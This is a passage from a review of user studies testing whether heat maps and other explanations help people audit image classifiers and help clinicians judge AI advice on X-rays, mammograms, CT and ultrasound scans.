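These cases show that explanations can help find faults, but not how often they do. An auditor who studies hundreds of heat maps and finds nothing has little to publish, and cannot tell whether the classifier is sound or has faults that the maps don't reveal. A company that finds a shortcut in its own product may fix it without reporting it. The published cases are therefore mostly successes, and nobody knows how many attempts there were. DeGrave writes that medical classifiers have been shown to depend on spurious cues in a few cases, but that the extent of this dependence "is not known".

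Some missed faults are known because a better audit found them later. Several groups that developed COVID-19 classifiers had published their own heat maps, but according to DeGrave, each group published only one to three and did not involve medical experts. So few maps were unlikely to reveal the markers. Even Lapuschkin and colleagues, who developed LRP and knew what a shortcut looked like, overlooked the aeroplane borders until they clustered the maps. To estimate how often people miss a fault, researchers have to know beforehand which classifiers are faulty. They can, for example, plant shortcuts and ask people to find them.

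## Experiments in which people use explanations to judge a classifier

Researchers test whether explanations help people judge a classifier by asking them to find a planted fault, predict the classifier's answers, decide whether its labels are right, or estimate its accuracy. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps that together include all of these tasks. Müller considered only how well participants performed, not how much they trusted or liked the maps, because people often give good ratings to explanations that don't improve their performance.

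Of the 68 studies, 47 compared performance with and without explanations. Heat maps improved performance in 26 of these, made no difference in 33 and made performance worse in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study may report different results for different conditions or measures. They are a rough guide at best, since they don't reflect the size of the effects. Müller included studies regardless of their quality, and only 36 of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

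### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the image

Müller divides the studies by what participants have to think about. In a task about the AI, they work out what the classifier is doing, for example whether it will label a photograph "cat" or whether it relies on a caption. In a task about the image, they decide what the picture shows, with the classifier's help. Auditors mostly do tasks about the AI, while doctors mostly do tasks about the image.

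Heat maps helped more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image. They helped mostly when the classifier was wrong in the first kind of task, and only when it was right in the second. Müller finds this plausible because the maps serve different purposes in the two. An inspector who sees that a map highlights a hospital's marker learns that something is wrong with the classifier. A doctor wants to find the diseased tissue, so a map can help her if the label is correct and the map highlights the right patch of lung. If the label is wrong, the map may draw her attention to the wrong place.

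The evidence for tasks about the image is limited. Müller cites five studies, one of which used medical images. The other four concern learning to tell similar categories apart, and Müller's own tables list two of these as tasks about the AI. The finding for tasks about the AI also has exceptions. If a classifier confuses two similar species, the map may highlight the same parts of the animal whether the label is right or wrong, so participants learn nothing about the error from it.

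### Predicting a classifier's answer

Somebody who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 participants who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. To prepare, they looked at 12 similar training images and the network's answers, six of which were correct and six wrong. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a heat map for the photograph they were predicting, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

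Participants with heat maps correctly predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's answers, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent, more than either group, though participants could not have known this.

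The network's errors were the hardest to predict. Across both groups, participants correctly predicted the network's answer for 79.4 per cent of the photographs in which it correctly detected the animal, 46.9 per cent of those in which it detected an animal that was not there, and 36.7 per cent of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 42.9 per cent. Participants who saw heat maps correctly predicted 49.2 per cent of the false detections and 43.8 per cent of the misses. If the two groups were equally large, those without maps must have scored about 45 and 30 per cent, and nearly all of the maps' benefit came from better predictions of the network's errors. This fits Müller's pattern, but Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm conclusions about separate kinds of answer.

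The maps also changed what participants believed the network was using. Parts that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines, made up 83.9 per cent of the features named by participants with maps, compared with 54.6 per cent for those without. Participants with maps mentioned background and colour less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that heat maps may lead people to overlook general properties such as contrast or lighting.

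Whether maps help people predict answers also depends on the images. Colin and colleagues ran three experiments in 2022 in which participants studied a classifier's answers with heat maps and then predicted its answers to new images. According to Müller, the maps helped when the classifier had a bias that participants could discover and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but not when it often confused two species of fox. The maps became less useful as the distinguishing features became more alike. Participants in a comparison condition saw maps of whatever was conspicuous in the image, computed without the classifier. They predicted the classifier's answers less well than participants with no map, so the real maps must have contained some information about the classifier.

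### Accepting or rejecting a label

Users of a finished product more often have to decide whether to accept a label than to predict one. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, gave this task to 320 lay people. Each saw 30 test images with the classifier's label and confidence score, and said whether the label was right. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw either a heat map or the three most similar training images from the class the classifier had chosen. Müller counts this as a task about the image, since participants can solve it by recognising the object, but it also tests whether they notice the classifier's mistakes.

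One of the three kinds of heat map had nothing to do with the classifier. Separate software produced it by marking the most conspicuous object. The average share of correct decisions was as follows:

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence score | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map from Extremal Perturbation, which finds the pixels that best preserve the label | 73.9% | 56.7% |
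| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, participants made significantly better decisions with similar images than with Grad-CAM. Their results did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map, so they did about as well with a map that did not depend on the classifier as with one meant to explain it. For dog breeds, they made significantly worse decisions with similar images or Extremal Perturbation maps than with no explanation.

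Similar images from the training data can help people notice a wrong label. When the classifier labelled a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", the retrieved lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so participants could see the mistake. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label. Similar images are less useful if the user cannot tell the classes apart. When the classifier labelled a Bernese mountain dog "Gordon setter", the explanation showed lay people three dogs that looked much like it, which tended to make them accept the wrong label.

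The results also depend on the proportion of wrong labels. Two thirds of the test images had wrong labels, and the researchers had slightly altered half of these images to fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy for unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. They compared participants with a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence score. On everyday photographs, the rule was right in 80.8 per cent of cases, and participants who saw only the confidence score were right in 84.8 per cent. All three kinds of heat map added roughly another 2 to 4 percentage points. For dog breeds, the rule was right in 81.1 per cent of cases, and participants with heat maps did worse. Those who saw similar images reached 82.9 per cent, although this format had lowered accuracy when the test included altered images.

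In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, technical knowledge did not make up for the weakness of the maps. The five with Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time, and the six with similar images were right 76.7 per cent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also found that maps that located the object more accurately did not reliably lead to better decisions, with correlations ranging from −0.12 to 0.22.

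*HIVE*, a 2022 evaluation by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, addressed the problem that people can recognise the object themselves. In one task, participants saw a photograph and four heat maps, one for each candidate class. The classes had labels such as "class 1" instead of names, so participants could only use the maps to choose between them. Participants did better than random guessing, but Müller notes that this was not true for every combination of explanation method and correct or incorrect prediction. Random guessing is also a weak standard, because a useful explanation should help people do better than they would without it.

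*HIVE* also asked participants whether they agreed with the classifier's predictions, and some accepted wrong ones after seeing the explanation. Müller suggests this happened because the maps for right and wrong predictions looked almost identical. Another study in the review found that people tend to infer that a classifier is correct when its map highlights informative parts of the picture. This would explain how a map can increase agreement without improving accuracy.

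### Estimating accuracy and comparing maps with mathematical scores

Anyone deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs to know how often it correctly labels images in a given class. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 classes, such as ostriches, participants saw three photographs with heat maps and estimated the percentage of images in the class that the classifier labelled correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs, shown without maps, it would label correctly.

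With Grad-CAM, the estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average. The error was 2.2 points larger with Guided Backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME, and both differences were significant. Participants' predictions of whether the network would classify a photograph correctly were wrong in 37 per cent of cases with Grad-CAM and about 40 per cent with LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, so asking users which maps they liked would not have revealed that Grad-CAM helped them more. Because all participants saw maps, the experiment cannot establish whether even Grad-CAM was better than no map.

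Kares and colleagues also rated the maps with seven mathematical scores. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when researchers scrambled the network's weights, came first on four of them, including a deletion test and a measure of how much of the map falls on the object. Some scores were better for the classes where participants' estimates were further off. One example was LIME's score on a test of faithfulness, in which the highlighted pixels are put back into a blurred image. With only 12 classes, these associations may reflect peculiarities of the classes, but they are a poor basis for replacing user studies with scores.

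### Recommending a faulty model

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, provided early evidence that explanations help people recognise a faulty classifier. They deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants saw some of its predictions, then explanations for the same predictions, and trusted it less after seeing the explanations. Alqaraawi and colleagues object that the classifier had only two classes and an obvious bias, so the result may not apply to more complex cases.

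Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested several kinds of fault. They first checked whether heat maps contain the evidence needed to find a shortcut. They trained a network on pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network identified the backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures without an animal, and the heat maps emphasised the backgrounds.

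Next, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group of maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
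|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They were less certain about the model that relied on the background. For each type of map, most said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating for this model was the same as for the sound model.

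Müller counts this experiment as evidence that heat maps help people detect bias, since two of the three medians fell from 4 to 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models from the maps. Müller and Adebayo's group differ mainly in what they expect of the tester. A drop of two points is useful if a low rating leads to further tests, but some faulty models will get through if the tester's rating decides whether the company sells the model.

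### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

A quality tester may not know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore compared people who knew about possible shortcuts with people who did not. They planted three shortcuts, which were a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and scored the model by the fraction that changed to the class associated with the shortcut. For example, if the tag goes with X-rays of young children's hands, and adding it to 100 X-rays of older patients moves 90 of them into the children's class, the score is 0.9. They classed models scoring above 0.85 as faulty and those below 0.1 as normal.

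In one experiment, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, assessed dog-breed classifiers. They saw SmoothGrad maps, results from TCAV (which tests a model's sensitivity to a named concept), the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. One group learned beforehand which shortcuts the model might be using. For that group, only TCAV was effective for detecting a faulty model, and only when the shortcut was visible. None of the explanations was effective for the other group.

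The researchers also compared the explanations without using participants. When they knew the shortcut, the heat maps and TCAV could reveal a tag or stripes, but were less effective for background blur. To simulate an inspector who doesn't know the shortcut, they compared explanations of faulty and normal models on images that didn't contain the shortcut. If these look alike, they give the inspector no reason for suspicion. None of the methods reliably separated the two kinds of model.

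An inspector's suspicion changes the result partly because it determines which images they examine. A model that relies on a tag may behave normally on images without one, so its heat maps for those images may look normal too. An inspector who suspects the tag will pick images that contain it and request the heat map for the associated class. TCAV depends even more on suspicion, because analysts can only use it to test concepts they have already thought of.

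Prior knowledge also affects how people interpret heat maps. Somebody who knows about hospital tags may see a highlighted patch in the corner of an X-ray as a fault, while somebody who has never heard of them may take it for noise. But Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps sometimes pointed to a shortcut that a normal model did not use, so an inspector who expects a tag may wrongly conclude that the model relies on it.

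These results are compatible with the audit in which heat maps exposed an unsuspected copyright tag, because that tag was common enough for the auditors to come across it. The comparison of images without the shortcut assumes that an inspector never sees the shortcut, which is realistic for a rare marker or a test set from a single hospital but too pessimistic for a common marker.

The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, stating that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The paper also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. However, an inspector usually has only one model and may not be able to see a difference that a calculation can detect between two.

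### Tasks from model development

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave 43 people with experience in machine learning two tasks that developers face: choosing between models and anticipating how a model will behave in new conditions. They excluded one participant who had misunderstood the instructions. For the first task, the researchers trained one network to detect buses and trains, and another on data in which cars, vans and trucks had wrongly replaced buses and trains. Participants studied 32 examples and then judged which network was more likely to label each of 12 new images correctly. For the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's label.

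One group saw no heat maps. The others saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an artificial "oracle", either throughout or only while studying the examples. The researchers designed the oracle to be as helpful as possible. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the right answer.

Participants chose the better network in 67.8 per cent of cases without maps and in 75.6 per cent with the oracle throughout, which was not a significant improvement. Averages for the real maps ranged from 48.9 per cent, when participants had SmoothGrad throughout, to 80.0 per cent, when they had it only for the examples. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the blurring task, accuracy was 56.9 per cent without maps and at most 68.1 per cent with them, which was also not a significant difference.

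With about six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of several percentage points. People with an explanation designed to give away the answer were still wrong about a quarter of the time, which is a more informative result. Im and colleagues report that participants interpreted the oracle maps in widely different ways, even though the maps followed a few simple rules.

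When participants described the networks, five of the 12 people with oracle maps noticed that one network mistook cars for buses and trains, as did one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with real maps. In the blurring task, blurring did not change the label if the network had found no bus or train to begin with. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, but only three of the 24 with real maps did. The real maps may have drawn attention to details of single images and away from a pattern that was easy to see in the labels.

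### Varying how correct an explanation is

These experiments do not show whether people would do better with more faithful explanations. Comparing Grad-CAM with LIME cannot settle this, because their maps also differ in shape and detail. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the appearance of the explanation the same and changed only how correct it was. Their 200 participants looked at curves rather than images. Each curve fluctuated randomly, with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. A coloured band marked the section that a simulated AI was supposedly using.

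With a fully correct explanation, the band covered the added peak or valley. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the band so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent still overlapped. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average share of correct predictions |
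|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Participants predicted answers significantly less accurately when explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, and going from 70 to 55 made no meaningful difference. The 51 participants with fully correct explanations were split: 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others scored close to chance. In the two groups with the least correct explanations, nobody got more than 15 right.

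Participants' confidence in their own understanding declined much less. Among those given fully correct explanations, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 per cent when the explanations were 70 per cent correct and 37 per cent when they were 55 per cent correct. Only 14 of the 51 people in the fully correct group could describe the rule.

Baer and colleagues chose curves because participants could not fall back on everyday knowledge. The same loss of correctness might matter less with photographs, where people can often recognise the object and ignore a poor heat map, or more with X-rays if a misplaced patch looks medically convincing. The percentages therefore cannot be used to set a standard for how faithful an image heat map must be. The simulated AI was also always right and used the proper rule, so participants never had to recognise a faithful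 explanation of a bad rule, such as a heat map that correctly marks a hospital's tag.

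## Experiments with clinicians reading X-rays and scans

Unlike the people who judged Baer and colleagues' curves, a clinician reading an X-ray can draw on what she already knows. This may help her notice that a highlighted patch makes no sense, but it may also help her think of medical reasons for a wrong label. To test this, researchers have clinicians diagnose using an AI's advice, with and without an explanation, and include cases where the advice is wrong. Many experiments also have clinicians read images without AI, which shows whether the advice is useful. Only comparing advice with and without an explanation shows what the explanation adds.

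### What 51 studies measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Thirty-seven used heat maps or other methods that score parts of the input. In 21 of the 51, experts only inspected the explanations or clinicians only gave their opinions, so these studies could not show whether explanations changed a diagnosis.

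The reviewers judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, regardless of its design, and about two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer.

In 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' trust, explanations increased it. Explanations also improved clinicians' decisions in 23 of 34 studies. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found a benefit, both with formats designed to make clinicians question the AI. Two found harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results.

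The count of 23 successes is generous. It includes an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right in 82.5 per cent of cases without AI, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The prediction and map together improved accuracy by 6.0 percentage points, but the map added only 0.8 of these, which was not significant. The maps led some neurosurgeons to change their grades, but 31 per cent of those changes were incorrect.

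Two other studies with a low risk of bias were also discouraging. In one, more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate at assessing breast cancer. These explanations were also harder to understand and did not affect trust. In the other, 45 physicians in an emergency department received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, but did not change their diagnoses.

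Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that use examples, such as counterfactual images or similar cases. Their strongest evidence is the *GANterfactual* experiment, in which 118 participants understood and trusted counterfactual images more than heat maps from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. But the participants had no medical training, so the experiment cannot show that counterfactual images help clinicians diagnose.

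The reviewers also favour explanations that use clinical concepts. For prostate MRI, ten radiologists found heat maps hard to interpret and inaccurate about where lesions were, while seven radiologists in another study responded well to an interactive tool that used concepts. Both studies are small, and they differ in more than the type of explanation.

### Right and wrong labels with good and bad explanations

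*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when the quality of an AI's explanation does not match the quality of its advice. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's label alone, the label with a Grad-CAM map, the label with a text explanation, and the label with both. The label named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The labels and explanations came from a real model, but the researchers selected the X-rays so that 30 per cent of the labels were wrong.

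The model first chooses a label. A text generator trained on sentences from radiology reports then uses that label and the image features to write a rationale that matches the label, whether or not the label is correct.

Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct medical information it contained. These ratings do not measure faithfulness. When a label was wrong, the radiologists rated how well the explanation pointed out findings that would be relevant to it. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gave four combinations. The examples come from their X-rays:

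| | Explanation with a lower rating | Explanation with a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | *Confusing*: the model correctly detects aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), but the poor explanation makes participants doubt it | *Convincing*: the model correctly detects pneumonia, and the good explanation helps participants accept it |
| **Label wrong** | *Revealing*: the model wrongly reports a collapsed part of the lung, and the poor explanation helps participants notice the error | *Misleading*: the model wrongly reports bleeding in the lungs, and the good explanation persuades participants to agree |

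Across all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. On X-rays with wrong labels, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the text was misleading, they were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

Text also made participants more willing to accept correct labels. When a correct label came with a poor explanation, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map. This was because they agreed with the AI more often, rather than because they judged the labels better. They agreed in 67.3 per cent of cases with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions.

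Combining text with a heat map helped participants tell right labels from wrong ones, but only when the explanation was convincing or revealing. In those cases they were 6.3 points more accurate than with the label alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heat map alone. A benefit of the combination remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but some of their other results did not. When the explanation was confusing or misleading, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with the combination, although the second drop was not quite statistically significant.

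Adding correct medical information to explanations would help when the classifier's label is right. But a poor explanation is a useful warning when the label is wrong, and improving its medical content without improving the classifier would remove that warning. The benefit to a hospital of combining text and heat maps therefore depends on how often the classifier's good explanations accompany right labels. Kayser and colleagues deliberately chose explanations from across the range of quality, so their averages can't be used to estimate this benefit for a particular product.

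Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average they ranked text alone highest and heat maps lowest, even below having no explanation. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. A hospital that chose the format its staff liked best might choose the one that made them most likely to accept errors.

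### Longer explanations from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about text explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four conditions: no AI, a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The advice came from GPT-4, a general language model that accepts images, not from a classifier with a fixed list of labels.

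Radiologists shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the plain diagnosis. Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy over reading without AI. Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct. This table gives the share of GPT-4's diagnoses that radiologists adopted, counting only the first diagnosis in the list.

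| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. Radiologists adopted correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors as when it did not, which suggests that they were not checking it closely.

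Another reason for the better results is that GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75 per cent for the plain diagnosis and 65 per cent for the first item on the list. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning, but it was no longer significant among patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise, because there were only 20 patients and the three formats gave only four, five and seven wrong diagnoses.

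Kayser and colleagues compared text with heat maps, while Spitzer and colleagues compared several kinds of text. Their results are compatible. Text can make people more likely to agree with an AI, and some ways of writing it are riskier than others.

### Heat maps and altered mammography advice

Clinicians also over-rely on AI advice that comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when an AI that gave no reasons suggested the wrong category for a mammogram. To find out whether heat maps make this over-reliance worse, researchers therefore need to compare wrong advice that includes a heat map with equally wrong advice that doesn't.

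AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms first unaided, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM map, with at least a month between readings. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had shifted 30 per cent of the recommendations by one step on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks.

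In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own decision. They followed the wrong advice in 36.1 per cent of these cases without a map and in 17.8 per cent with one. In the other half, they decided first, then changed a correct decision to match the wrong advice in 33.9 per cent of cases without a map and 17.2 per cent with one. On mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy was 90.1 per cent with the AI and maps and 86.2 per cent unaided, a gain that includes the effect of the advice itself.

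These are the best results for heat maps in any of these experiments, but the study's design leaves two other possible explanations. First, the radiologists always saw the maps last, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time. Second, the researchers had altered the recommendations but not the network. If the maps still explained the network's original output, they did not match the altered advice, and the radiologists may have noticed the mismatch and become suspicious. When a classifier makes a real error, the map comes from the same faulty computation as the label and may look convincing.

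By contrast, in a larger mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical information. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because Rezazade Mehrizi's team had made the explanations by hand. A person drawing a map can make it look equally tidy whether the suggestion is right or wrong, which may be why these maps did not help radiologists notice the wrong ones.

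Clinicians may also disregard a heat map. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), 12 radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports each read 18 X-ray examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder. They read them first without AI, then with Grad-CAM maps from a real classifier, and finally with the classifier's label, normal or abnormal. For abnormal examinations, the radiographers disagreed with the maps about the location of the abnormality 45.8 per cent of the time. Yet the classifier's label matched the radiographers' majority opinion for 26 of the 30 examinations in the study. The radiographers said they would change their decision in response to the AI in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

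The radiographers trusted the map more when it agreed with their own reading, so their trust depended on its plausibility. This makes the map least useful when a radiographer has made a mistake. If she has overlooked a fracture, for example, she may distrust a correct map because it highlights a place where she saw nothing. The experiment cannot show how often this happened, because its correct answers were the radiographers' own majority opinions.

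### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians may lose more by ignoring a good classifier than by relying on it too much. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 people to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices (other physicians and trainees), according to Yesil (2026) in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, a summary of the final paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI's advice was wrong in 20 per cent of cases.

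Rejecting correct advice lowered diagnostic performance more than following wrong advice did. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain, so they often lost its benefit when they most needed help. Annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, especially on scans where the bleed was hard to see. The annotations did not save time, perhaps because participants had to check the marked areas.

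Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for correct advice with annotations, compared with no AI. If a reader is right in 80 per cent of cases without AI, her odds of being right are 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 1.84 gives odds of 7.36, or an accuracy of about 88 per cent. Because the comparison is with no AI, part of this improvement would have come from the prediction alone.

Whether under-reliance (rejecting right advice) or over-reliance (following wrong advice) causes more errors depends partly on how often the advice is wrong. For example, a clinician might reject 15 per cent of right advice and follow 40 per cent of wrong advice. If 10 of 50 predictions are wrong, she rejects 6 of the 40 right ones and follows 4 of the wrong ones, so under-reliance causes more errors. If 15 of the 50 are wrong, the same behaviour leads her to reject about 5 of the 35 right ones and follow 6 of the wrong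 ones, so over-reliance causes more. Two experiments can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which problem deserves more attention if 20 per cent of the advice is wrong in one and 30 per cent in the other. Counting errors this way also gives a missed bleed and a false alarm equal weight, although few patients would consider them equally bad.

Other experiments found that clinicians rely too little on AI. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays and other material, and received the AI's advice only after making their own decision. The advice raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points. Ignoring it was more common and did more damage than following it wrongly. Deciding before seeing the advice may itself encourage under-reliance, because clinicians may be less willing to change an answer once they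 have committed to it.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence. If a radiologist and a classifier both react to the same hazy patch, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readings. A faithful heat map could in principle help by showing the radiologist that the classifier used the same patch, but an experiment would have to test whether radiologists interpret it that way.

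### Large differences between clinicians

An average can also hide that explanations help some clinicians and harm others. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each clinician assessed 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart: first without AI, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The model was a version of ProtoPNet that sorted the images into 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Its explanation showed which parts of the image resembled parts of training images of known age.

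The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 days with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 days with the explanations. Only the first improvement was significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

Individual results varied much more than the averages show. With explanations, the error fell for six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician agreed with the model for 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations and for 98 per cent afterwards. Another, whose agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

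To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues calculated the "weight of advice":

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

If a clinician first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 26 and she settles on 27, the weight is 0.75 because she moved three of the four weeks toward the model's estimate. The weight is 0 if she keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the model's. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, which was not a significant change.

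The weight does not measure whether a clinician was right to move towards the model's estimate, so the researchers also compared the model's estimate and the clinician's first estimate with the true age. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards a model estimate that was closer to the true age than her own, or did not move towards one that was further away. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8 per cent of cases without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, again not a significant difference. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly when they saw explanations, although their accuracy had not reliably improved.

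Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards judged the explanations helpful did tend to have improved, whereas people in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues preferred a format that made them accept more errors. But a clinician cannot use an opinion formed afterwards to decide whether to look at explanations in the first place.

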